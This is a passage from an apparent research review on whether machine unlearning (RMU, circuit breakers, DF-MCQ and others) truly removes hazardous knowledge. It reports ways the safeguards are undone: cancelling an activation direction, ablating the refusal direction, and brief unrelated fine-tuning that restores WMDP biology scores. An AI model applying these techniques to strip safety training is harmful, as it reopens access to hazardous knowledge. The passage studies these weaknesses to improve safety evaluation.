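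The researchers conclude that DF-MCQ truly removes knowledge, but their evidence is weak. DF-MCQ trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the options, so an even spread on similar questions shows only that the training worked. A model could learn to do this whenever it recognises the person's name, while keeping the knowledge. A blocked model also declines to answer, and the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model declined. Even then, it answered yes to true statements more often than to false ones, though with only 23 true statements the gap may be chance. They tested the model only by asking it questions, which can't distinguish a thorough block from removal. The researchers themselves see no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

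WHP+ and DF-MCQ both damage knowledge related to what they target. After WHP+, the model placed Rantzau, the German birthplace of one of the people it was made to forget, in the state of New York. After DF-MCQ, the model's score on multiple-choice questions about related facts fell by 13.5 points. NPO did worse than either method on questions about other people. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 91.2% to 76.9%, and Sun and colleagues left NPO out of their later tests.

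### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on activations instead of text. It is the final form of the method that Li and colleagues first built around the difference between novice and expert prompts. In RMU, a random direction replaces that difference. The developer chooses a layer, draws a random direction u of length 1 and a large number c, and keeps both fixed throughout training. Let h be the treated model's activation at that layer and h₀ the original model's. The two terms are

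L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The forget term is lowest when every hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activation. The retain term is lowest when all other text produces its usual activation.

In Zephyr-7B, training targets the output of layer 7 and changes weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. The weights in the other 29 layers stay the same, so those layers keep whatever they store, and training can only change the inputs that reach them. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically that pushing a middle layer towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens, which is one reason the changed inputs are enough to ruin the answers.

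Test scores after unlearning suggest that the knowledge has been removed. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on WMDP cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B's biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Li and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark with the earlier version of the method, wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

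RMU preserves general ability better than gradient ascent does, but it also damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The overall MMLU score falls only slightly, while scores in introductory virology and computer security fall sharply. The retain set, WikiText, does little to protect either subject. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on biology and computing, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

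The model also becomes less fluent, mainly on the target topic, where it produces gibberish. The method is also hard to set up. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most of the many settings tried on Llama-3 8B either left the model unaffected or badly harmed it.

### Cancelling one direction

Since the forget term gives every hazardous text the same target, RMU may work by adding one shared disturbance, like the block in the toy memory. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B by comparing the original and treated models' activations on hazardous prompts. The activations were nearly the same until layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7. At layer 8 they diverged sharply, and the treated model's activations became much larger.

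Arditi and Chughtai estimated the disturbance by averaging the difference between the two models' activations, which gave one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then stopped the treated model from using either direction. Without being retrained or shown any answers, the model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of the WMDP score it had lost in biology and 45% of what it had lost in cybersecurity.

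The repair was incomplete. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one, the RMU model produced little but blank lines, and the repaired model replied fluently that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU changes components that used to help answer hazardous questions so that they produce the disturbance instead. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive. If they are right, RMU mostly blocks access to knowledge but also removes some of it. Even the removed knowledge may be easy to restore, since *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* reports that light retraining can reverse much unlearning.

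Other tests recovered more of the lost accuracy. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) shows that removing a direction raised an RMU model's score on WMDP biology from 28.0% to 61.2%. The original model scored 64.5%, so this recovered about 91% of the loss.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small replication, ran the test on six treated versions of Llama-3-8B. The untreated model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know.

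| Method | WMDP biology | After cancelling a direction | MMLU before cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 62.5% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed rise | 54.7% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | no confirmed rise | 24.9% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 47.3% |

The direction comes from a comparison with the original model, so it brings in outside information. Feng and colleagues raise this risk about tests of unlearning in general. But the direction is an average over many prompts and was not fitted to the answers. In the replication, random directions and a matched control direction produced no significant recovery, so the test probably did not supply the knowledge.

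A higher score overstates how much knowledge a model has recovered. In the replication, only 40% to 47% of the RMU models' explanations for answers that had changed supported the correct option. Some of this was damage from the unlearning itself, because even for answers that had been right all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations did so. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so NPO's rise to 56.4% is hard to interpret as recovered knowledge.

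The failed attempts to recover knowledge are also poor evidence that it was removed. The model treated with gradient difference scored 24.9% on MMLU, which is about chance for four-option questions. It had lost the ability to answer questions on any subject, so its low WMDP score is little evidence about its knowledge of biology in particular.

In the same replication, unlearning and refusal worked independently in the ILU-RMU model. Cancelling the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not change the WMDP score. In the IDK-AP model, unlearning itself eliminated ordinary refusals. The original Llama refused 98% of harmful requests, while the IDK-AP model refused none. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have missed this loss.

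### What the target direction does

RMU's random direction is not the only choice. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced it with directions that track a recognisable property, such as truthfulness or refusal. They trained the activation on each hazardous text towards

h₀ + c·v

where v is the chosen direction. This target contains the original activation in full. If training reached it exactly, anyone who subtracted c·v would have h₀ back. Yet with a random v, the method cut Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, which is chance. A model can fail the benchmark completely under a loss whose stated goal preserves everything that the layer computed.

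The disturbance has to push in the same direction throughout training. The WMDP score fell to 26.5% when Dang and colleagues kept one random direction, but stayed at 53.1% when they drew a new one at each step, because the pushes cancelled out and the activations hardly moved. Adding a direction to the activations of a model without this training affected either both WMDP and MMLU scores or neither. The training seems to teach the model when to apply the disturbance, which requires it to recognise the topic.

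That recognition is imprecise, so the choice of direction changes behaviour on unrelated prompts:

- With a refusal direction, Llama-3-8B went from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them. A random direction raised the figure only to 4.8%.
- With a truthfulness direction, Mistral-7B gained an average of 12.7 points on open questions about common misconceptions.
- With a direction for naming capitals, Zephyr-7B's accuracy at giving a country's capital without being told the task rose from 24.6% to 69.0%.

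Dang and colleagues also tried the opposite, training the model to remove a direction from its activations on hazardous text. When they removed the refusal direction, Llama's refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone could therefore present a model as safer for having unlearned biology, even though the same training had disabled its refusals. Using a random target also has side effects. In one run, Mistral-7B labelled 93.2% of positive film reviews as neither positive nor negative. The researchers do not claim to erase knowledge and accept that their methods may only mask it.

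### Circuit breaking

RMU sends hazardous activations to a chosen place, while circuit breaking only turns them away from where they were. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the loss

L_forget = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) and L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖

where cos is the cosine between the treated and the original activation. The forget term reaches zero once the two are perpendicular. Early in training it carries nearly all the weight, and by the end the two terms count equally.

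An example with two-number activations shows that the forget loss can reach zero without removing any information. Suppose the treated model turns every hazardous activation (a, b) into (b, −a). The activation (3, 4) becomes (4, −3), and since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, the two are perpendicular. The same holds for every a and b, so the forget loss is zero. But the change is a quarter turn, and reversing it recovers each original activation exactly. Real training probably doesn't produce such an exact rotation.

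Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers without the preceding requests, because a model that already refuses such requests would otherwise never produce the activations they wanted to change. They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. Averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. An attack that manipulated the directions controlling refusal made the ordinary Llama comply with 91.2% of requests and the circuit-broken one with 8.7%, so this block does not depend on refusal.

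General ability fell by less than 1%, but refusals in ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. As with RMU, the model is meant to become incoherent on harmful text. The attacks all manipulated inputs or activations. None involved further training, which undid circuit breaking in the opening case.

Zou and colleagues describe their method, circuit breaking, as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but one of their comparisons suggests that it may simply detect harmful content and interrupt the answer. They added a small classifier to refusal-trained models that read the activations and stopped the answer when it detected harm. Across five of the test settings, the classifier reduced compliance from 32.6% to 6.8% for Llama, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. For Mistral, it reduced compliance from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared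 with 11.2%. The classifier's test was easier because the attackers didn't know it was there. Even so, it gave most of the protection without changing the model's weights.

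## What can probes of a model's internals show?

Zou and colleagues added a classifier that checked refusal-trained models' activations for signs of harm. Researchers who study unlearning use the same kind of tool, a probe, to look for knowledge that a treated model no longer expresses. If a probe detects the knowledge, and controls rule out other explanations, the knowledge is present in some of the model's activations. The weights may still hold the knowledge even if the probe detects nothing, because a probe reads only the activations that particular prompts produce.

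### How a linear probe works

Researchers run a frozen model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements about viruses, and record the activation h that each one produces at some layer. They then train a simple classifier on those activations:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A is a table of weights with one row for each label, b is a list of offsets and p contains the probability of each label. Each row of A is a direction, so the probe scores each label by how much of that label's direction the activation contains. Only A and b change during training. The researchers then test the probe on examples left out of training.

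### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They first trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to each word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict those labels instead. Because the random labels were unrelated to grammar, a probe could score well only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

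| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Its success on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

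The difference between the two scores is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task always gives a word like "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the random task on an untrained model and found much lower scores. The random-label score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe.

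An untrained network, with the same design but random weights, is a useful control. It still passes on its input in scrambled form, so a probe can pick up whatever is readable from the words alone. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that linear probes usually score much lower on untrained language models than on trained ones. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders were about the same for trained and random models.

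### Models that never saw the material

Neither control shows whether a treated model has kept something it was supposed to lose. To find out, researchers need to compare it with a model that never saw the material. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with image classifiers. They used several unlearning methods to make classifiers forget whole classes of pictures, and trained other classifiers from scratch without those classes. Then they froze each network and trained a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten ones.

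The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent. Random-label training teaches the model wrong labels for the forgotten classes, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to those classes. SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and to match it elsewhere. NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
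|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random-label training | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

The treated models themselves recognised at most 5.5% of the forgotten pictures. The higher probe scores do not prove that the models kept hidden knowledge, because a probe also scored 77.4% on a CIFAR-10 model that had never seen the class. Gao and colleagues explain that features learned from some classes transfer to others. For example, a network that has learned to recognise cats and horses already has much of what a probe needs to pick out dogs.

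By this standard, SCRUB and NegGrad+ left no sign of extra knowledge on CIFAR-10, while random-label training and SalUn scored about 15 points above the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, all four methods scored below the retrained model, so the probe gives no evidence that knowledge remained. The evidence of remaining knowledge is strongest on Tiny-ImageNet, where the treated models scored 24 to 27 points above the retrained one.

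Researchers can't take this baseline from another study. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also probed a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and found 98.2% for the original model and 45.1% for the retrained one, far below Gao and colleagues' 77.4%.

Gao and colleagues also repeated the unlearning but let it change only the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 93.1% accuracy on the others, slightly more than when it could change every layer. Because the earlier layers were unchanged, the unlearning could only block access to what they encoded, yet the model's answers looked just like those of a model unlearned across all its layers.

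The probe in these experiments learned from labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so part of the knowledge it detected came from those labels. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by training language models on sequences that follow known rules, then fine-tuning them on sequences that use only some of those rules. It fits the probe on the rules kept in fine-tuning and tests it on the deleted ones. The probe can do well only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones.

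Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, similarly test a probe on memorised sequences that they left out of its training, and find that a signal of memorisation carries over to these sequences. This shows that a model can carry a general sign of having memorised a text, but detecting that sign would not reveal what the text contained.

Some of the information that probes find seems to matter in practice. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that linear methods could still decode data from the activations of language models that were meant to have forgotten it. Known attacks that reconstruct the data tended to work better when more of the original information survived.

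### Why a failed probe proves little

Writing about RMU, Deeb and Roger noted that probes can miss knowledge that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) still bring out.

RMU's training target, the same activation c·u for every hazardous text, helps to explain why. If training reached it exactly, the probe would compute

A(c·u) + b

for every hazardous statement and would have to give them all the same label. On an equal mix of true and false statements, it would score 50%. Yet the later layers, whose weights RMU leaves unchanged, may hold knowledge that never shows up in the activations because the inputs that would draw it out no longer arrive.

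A different disturbance would not fool the probe at all. Suppose that a treatment adds the same list of numbers, c·g, to every activation, as the block in the toy memory does. Then

A(h + c·g) + b = Ah + (b + c·Ag)

A probe trained on the treated model can adjust its offsets to compensate for the change and score as well as before. The two treatments might leave the same amount of knowledge in the weights, but a probe would detect it after only one of them.

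### When no linear probe can succeed

A linear probe can also miss knowledge that is fully present in the activations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) edits activations so that a linear probe is certain to miss a chosen concept. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, proves exactly when a linear classifier must fail.

Let X be the activation and Z the label. The covariance between an entry of X and the indicator of label j, which is 1 for examples with that label and 0 for the rest, is

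P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

where E stands for an average. This is zero for every entry and label exactly when the average activation is the same for all labels. In that case, for any linear classifier and any convex loss L,

E[L(AX + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(A·E[X | Z] + b, Z)] = E[L(A·E[X] + b, Z)]

The inequality holds because the average of a convex function is never less than the function's value at the average. The equality holds because the average activation is the same for every label. In the last expression, the classifier's output no longer depends on the example, so it is a constant guess. So with zero covariance, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* also proves the converse.

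To reach zero covariance, the method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Among edits of this kind that give the guarantee, it changes the activations least. In a test on short biographies, linear classifiers could then predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

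Four points show how much can survive. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is their product:

| Activation | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both labels, so the covariance between activation and label is zero. A linear probe trained in the usual way therefore ends up with zero weights, gives both labels a probability of one half and scores 50%. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the activation's two numbers scores 100%, because their product determines the label.

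The guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. For example, a line set by hand to predict 1 only when the two numbers add up to more than 1 gets three of the four points right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still help rank examples by label when the averages are equal.

A model's layers are nonlinear, so the model might use information that no linear probe can find. A more flexible probe would catch some of this, but Hewitt and Liang's results show that such probes also learn more of the task themselves. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can hide a label from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data are generated. The LEACE method also leaves the knowledge that produces the activations in the weights, so it blocks access to that knowledge without removing it.

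### Putting features back

Researchers can change a treated model's activations, instead of reading them, to see whether it regains the targeted knowledge. Jang and colleagues, whose image model regained a class under such steering, applied this test to 12 unlearning methods. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on two sets of pictures, then used the methods to make it forget birds from one set and gas pumps from the other.

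A sparse autoencoder identified 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to gas pumps. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on the target class by more than 80 points and changed its accuracy on other classes by less than one. For each picture, Jang and colleagues then compared a feature's value in the original model, h_o, with its value in the treated one, h_t, and replaced the latter with

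h_t + 10(h_o − h_t)

So a feature with a value of 1 in the original model and 0 in the treated one becomes 10. The table shows the percentage of target pictures that each model recognised before and after this change at layer 10.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0 | 99.4 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 94.0 | 0 | 84.7 |
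| AdvNegGrad | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82.0 |
| RandomLabel | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100 | 0 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | 0 | 96.3 | 0 | 100 |
| L1-Sparse | 0 | 99.4 | 0 | 96.9 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 86.7 | 0 | 82.3 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 38.6 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| EU-K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 12 models recovered to above 80% on both classes. EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at zero. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class and that resetting layers deletes it.

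The retrained model complicates this conclusion because it recovered almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute the recovery to useful features that survived from pretraining, which is plausible because the pretraining used ImageNet-21K, a very large picture collection that includes birds. If so, the test works, but the retrained model was a flawed comparison.

The test may itself supply the knowledge it appears to recover. The inserted values come from the original model, which has learned to recognise birds and is given the same picture, and the formula exaggerates them. They could therefore carry the original model's answer into the retrained model. Pretraining alone also can't easily explain why the retrained model produced the label "bird", since its new training never paired that label with a bird. The inserted features may have lowered the scores of the other nine labels so much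 that "bird" scored highest.

The results contain some evidence for each reading. SCRUB's model recognised 0.3% of gas pumps when the original model's features were inserted at layer 8 and 95.9% when they were inserted at layer 10. The original model has done more of the processing by layer 10, which fits the idea that the test supplies the answer. But the same procedure gave 0% with EU-K, so the inserted features only help if the layers that receive them can use them. The EU-K result doesn't prove deletion either, because layers that start again from random weights may learn to represent pictures differently and so be unable to use the original model's features.

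*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that inserted values can also change a model's behaviour through a route the model never normally uses. For example, a network might turn an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and output twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. For an input of 1, the numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

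Now we take the activation for an input of 3, which is (3, 0, 3), and copy over only its component along the direction (1, 1, 0). The numbers become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3. This happens because the change activates a connection that had been idle, but it looks as if the network had stored x in that direction.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in a real language model where changing one direction in a layer reduced the measured effect by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activation gave −8%. It also notes other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful. Jang and colleagues' test lacks a control model trained from scratch without birds. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes this kind of control in a similar test for language models, using a model trained only on the retain set as its reference.

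### Old and new code

Language models that write code often use functions that a software library has since withdrawn, and some developers try to make the models unlearn the old usage. *Suppression is not Deletion* (ICML 2026) tested whether unlearning deletes the knowledge, applying four methods to code models with about 7 billion parameters. After each method, linear probes could distinguish old usage from new as well as they had before. The paper concludes that the methods stop models from writing the old code without erasing the underlying representation.

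Telling old usage from new is a weak test of retained knowledge. The data library pandas, for example, replaced the function append with concat. If the probe reads the model's activations on code that contains these names, it can separate them by spelling. A model that had never seen pandas, or even an untrained one, might pass. The virus example is different, because a false statement can use the same words as a true one.

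Even if a model does know the difference between withdrawn and current functions, developers may want it to keep that knowledge so that it can warn programmers about withdrawn ones. The two kinds of usage may also be hard to separate. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) found that methods that strongly suppressed withdrawn functions also disrupted models' use of current ones and their general coding. A better probe would test for a detail that the code itself doesn't reveal, such as the order of a withdrawn function's arguments.

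The other main result in *Suppression is not Deletion* is stronger evidence. A small amount of fine-tuning made models from two families write the old code again, with two libraries. Unless the fine-tuning examples left out the old functions being tested, this doesn't prove that the models had kept them.

### Networks small enough to read

All these tests infer what the weights hold from what a network does. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, a study from the ICLR 2026 conference, used networks so small that they could look at the weights directly. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula such as

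(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

Each bracket, called a clause, stands in for a concept. After training, some units in the first layer have clearly positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause, so a researcher can see where the network stores that clause.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make the networks forget one clause, and tuned each method until the network never recognised that clause but still recognised the others. Two of the methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, edit the trained network. The third, distillation, trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on examples that don't involve the clause. The researchers then measured the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after forgetting, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means perpendicular. They also fine-tuned the treated networks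 on only the other clauses, for up to 60 rounds, and counted how often the network again recognised the forgotten clause at least 80% of the time.

| Method | Distance, positive units | Recovered, no shared variables | Recovered, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | 6% |

The distances are for networks whose clauses share no variables, and those for shared variables are similar. Gradient ascent and task vectors blocked access to the clause. The networks no longer recognised it, although its pattern of weights was almost unchanged. The distilled networks' weights did not resemble the original pattern, and training on other clauses almost never restored the forgotten one.

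An indirect test can miss knowledge that a direct reading finds. Without shared variables, fine-tuning failed to revive the clause in 54% of the networks treated with gradient ascent, even though the direct reading showed that the pattern was still there. A researcher who had only the fine-tuning results might have concluded that the knowledge had been removed from those networks.

Slow recovery can also be misleading. When the fine-tuning data contained every clause, including the forgotten one, no distilled network reached 80% within 60 rounds. When the data contained only examples of the forgotten clause, the distilled networks typically reached 80% in 17 rounds, compared with 7 for networks that had undergone gradient ascent. How quickly a network learns something therefore depends on the other training data as well as on what the network already knows.

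Kodama and colleagues also examined how the clause returned. They compared each change that fine-tuning made to the weights with the change that would have undone the erasure. After erasure with task vectors, 96% to 100% of the length of the fine-tuning change lay along the same line, on average. Random changes in the 4 to 8 dimensions involved would have given roughly 30% to 40%, so training on other clauses was moving the weights back towards their original pattern.

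Gradient ascent and task vectors were also among the methods that best resisted probes in the image-generator tests. Image generators have far more weights than these small networks and may behave differently, but a network that resists probes may still have kept almost everything.

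## What does relearning reveal about unlearned models?

Researchers can retrain an unlearned large language model to see which facts it regains, though they can't read its weights as Kodama and colleagues read those of their small networks. If the model regains facts that weren't in the new training data, those facts were probably in its weights all along. By this test, unlearning leaves in place most of what a model learned in pre-training. Results are mixed for facts that researchers add later by fine-tuning.

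### Why fast relearning is ambiguous

In the simplest relearning test, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on its forget set and count the steps until its old score returns. The count means little without a baseline, because knowledge can return quickly if it is easy to learn, or slowly if the unlearning method has only made fine-tuning harder.

Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on only a few examples may be too weak to undo unlearning, while retraining on many examples from the same collection may teach the model some of the test answers. They avoid both problems by choosing facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, so they can retrain a model on hundreds of them and test it on the rest.

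### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger divided each of their datasets into five groups of 157 questions. They made a model forget all five groups, retrained it on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. They used four datasets:

- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and the year of each.
- MMLU contains questions from the academic exam, sorted into ten broad categories with little in common. Five of the categories serve as the retain set.
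- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test skills and any that resembled each other, with a filter so strict that most of the questions it removed were probably fine.
- Random Birthdays pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. No model could know these from pre-training, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

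Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on every wrong answer to each question. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and tests used multiple-choice questions. A method therefore had to suppress the fact itself, not just one way of asking for it. For the main results, Deeb and Roger tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

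They then calculated

recovery rate = (treated model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

with both accuracies measured on the 157 test questions. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

For the three datasets that models knew from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge came back even after correcting for them. For example, if the original model scores 60% and guessing alone would score 25%, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A treated model that scores 53% would have a rate of 88%, but it would have regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%.

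Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the unlearned material. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. RepNoise is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, but after a wide search for training settings, Deeb and Roger reached the same accuracy by fine-tuning the RepNoise model as by fine-tuning the original.

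### The birthdays that did not come back

The results for Random Birthdays were very different. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% is about what we would expect from a model that had never seen the list, since such a model reached at most 31.2%.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays did come back. Its dataset listed a few names more than once, with different birth years. After a reviewer for the ICLR conference asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the dataset and repeated the experiment. The correction reversed the result for two of the three methods. They don't explain why so few duplicates made such a difference.

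The corrected result deserves as much attention as the 88%, because it is some of the best evidence that unlearning can remove facts from a language model. Retraining can recover birthdays that are still in the weights, as the RMU result shows. To test this directly, Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly, and then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. The retain set was other random birthdays, so the training had to hide particular people's birthdays and keep the rest available. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

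Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that further training can easily reverse, which might explain why fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. Repetition may also matter. A well-known date probably appears in many pre-training documents, and unlearning on a few sentences may not affect every way the model has stored it.

Kodama and colleagues' work on how small networks encode knowledge suggests a less encouraging explanation. After gradient ascent, retraining revived a hidden clause much less often if that clause shared no variables with the others, even though the weights still held it. Random birthdays share little except their form, so retraining on some of them might not revive the others even if all of them were still in the weights.

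This explanation doesn't fit the other results well. The same kind of birthdays came back after RMU and in the experiment with separate layers, and the exact years of historical events, which are also largely unrelated to one another, came back too. The experiment can't settle whether the explanation is right, because the birthdays differ from the other facts both in being random and in when the model learned them, which was late.

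Deeb and Roger warn that testing unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning may make it look more robust than it is. In their tests, unlearning was much less robust for knowledge from pre-training, which is the source of most of the hazardous knowledge that safety work is concerned with.

### Recovery from school mathematics

Training on an unrelated subject also avoids teaching the answers. In the small replication, the researcher who cancelled directions in six treated versions of Llama-3-8B also fine-tuned those models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

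Cancelling the refusal direction had not restored any biology knowledge in ILU-RMU, the only model where that test worked properly. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In the other five models, the researcher either found no direction that cleanly controlled refusal or couldn't measure refusal meaningfully.

Training on mathematics had a much larger effect. The original Llama scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

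| Method | WMDP biology before | After mathematics | MMLU before | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

After training on school mathematics, the RMU model regained about 92% of what it had lost, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. School mathematics contains no virology, so this is strong evidence that RMU had blocked access to the knowledge rather than removing it. The training also recovered more than cancelling a direction did, which had raised the same model's score to only 53.9%.

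The other rises are harder to interpret. The project used the original WMDP questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that language models could score 50% to 55% on the biology part from the answer options alone. The NPO and gradient-difference models score no higher than that. Training on mathematics may have restored their ability to guess well, and only some of their knowledge of biology.

The written explanations support this caution. After the direction test, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers sampled had sound reasoning, and a smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern. In the first sample, 37% to 43% of the explanations contradicted the chosen answer or made no sense, compared with about 7% for the original Llama.

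This was one person's short project, with models of a single size, one unrelated dataset and small samples of text. But the RMU result is large, and it agrees with Deeb and Roger's.

### Sentence structure matters more than topic

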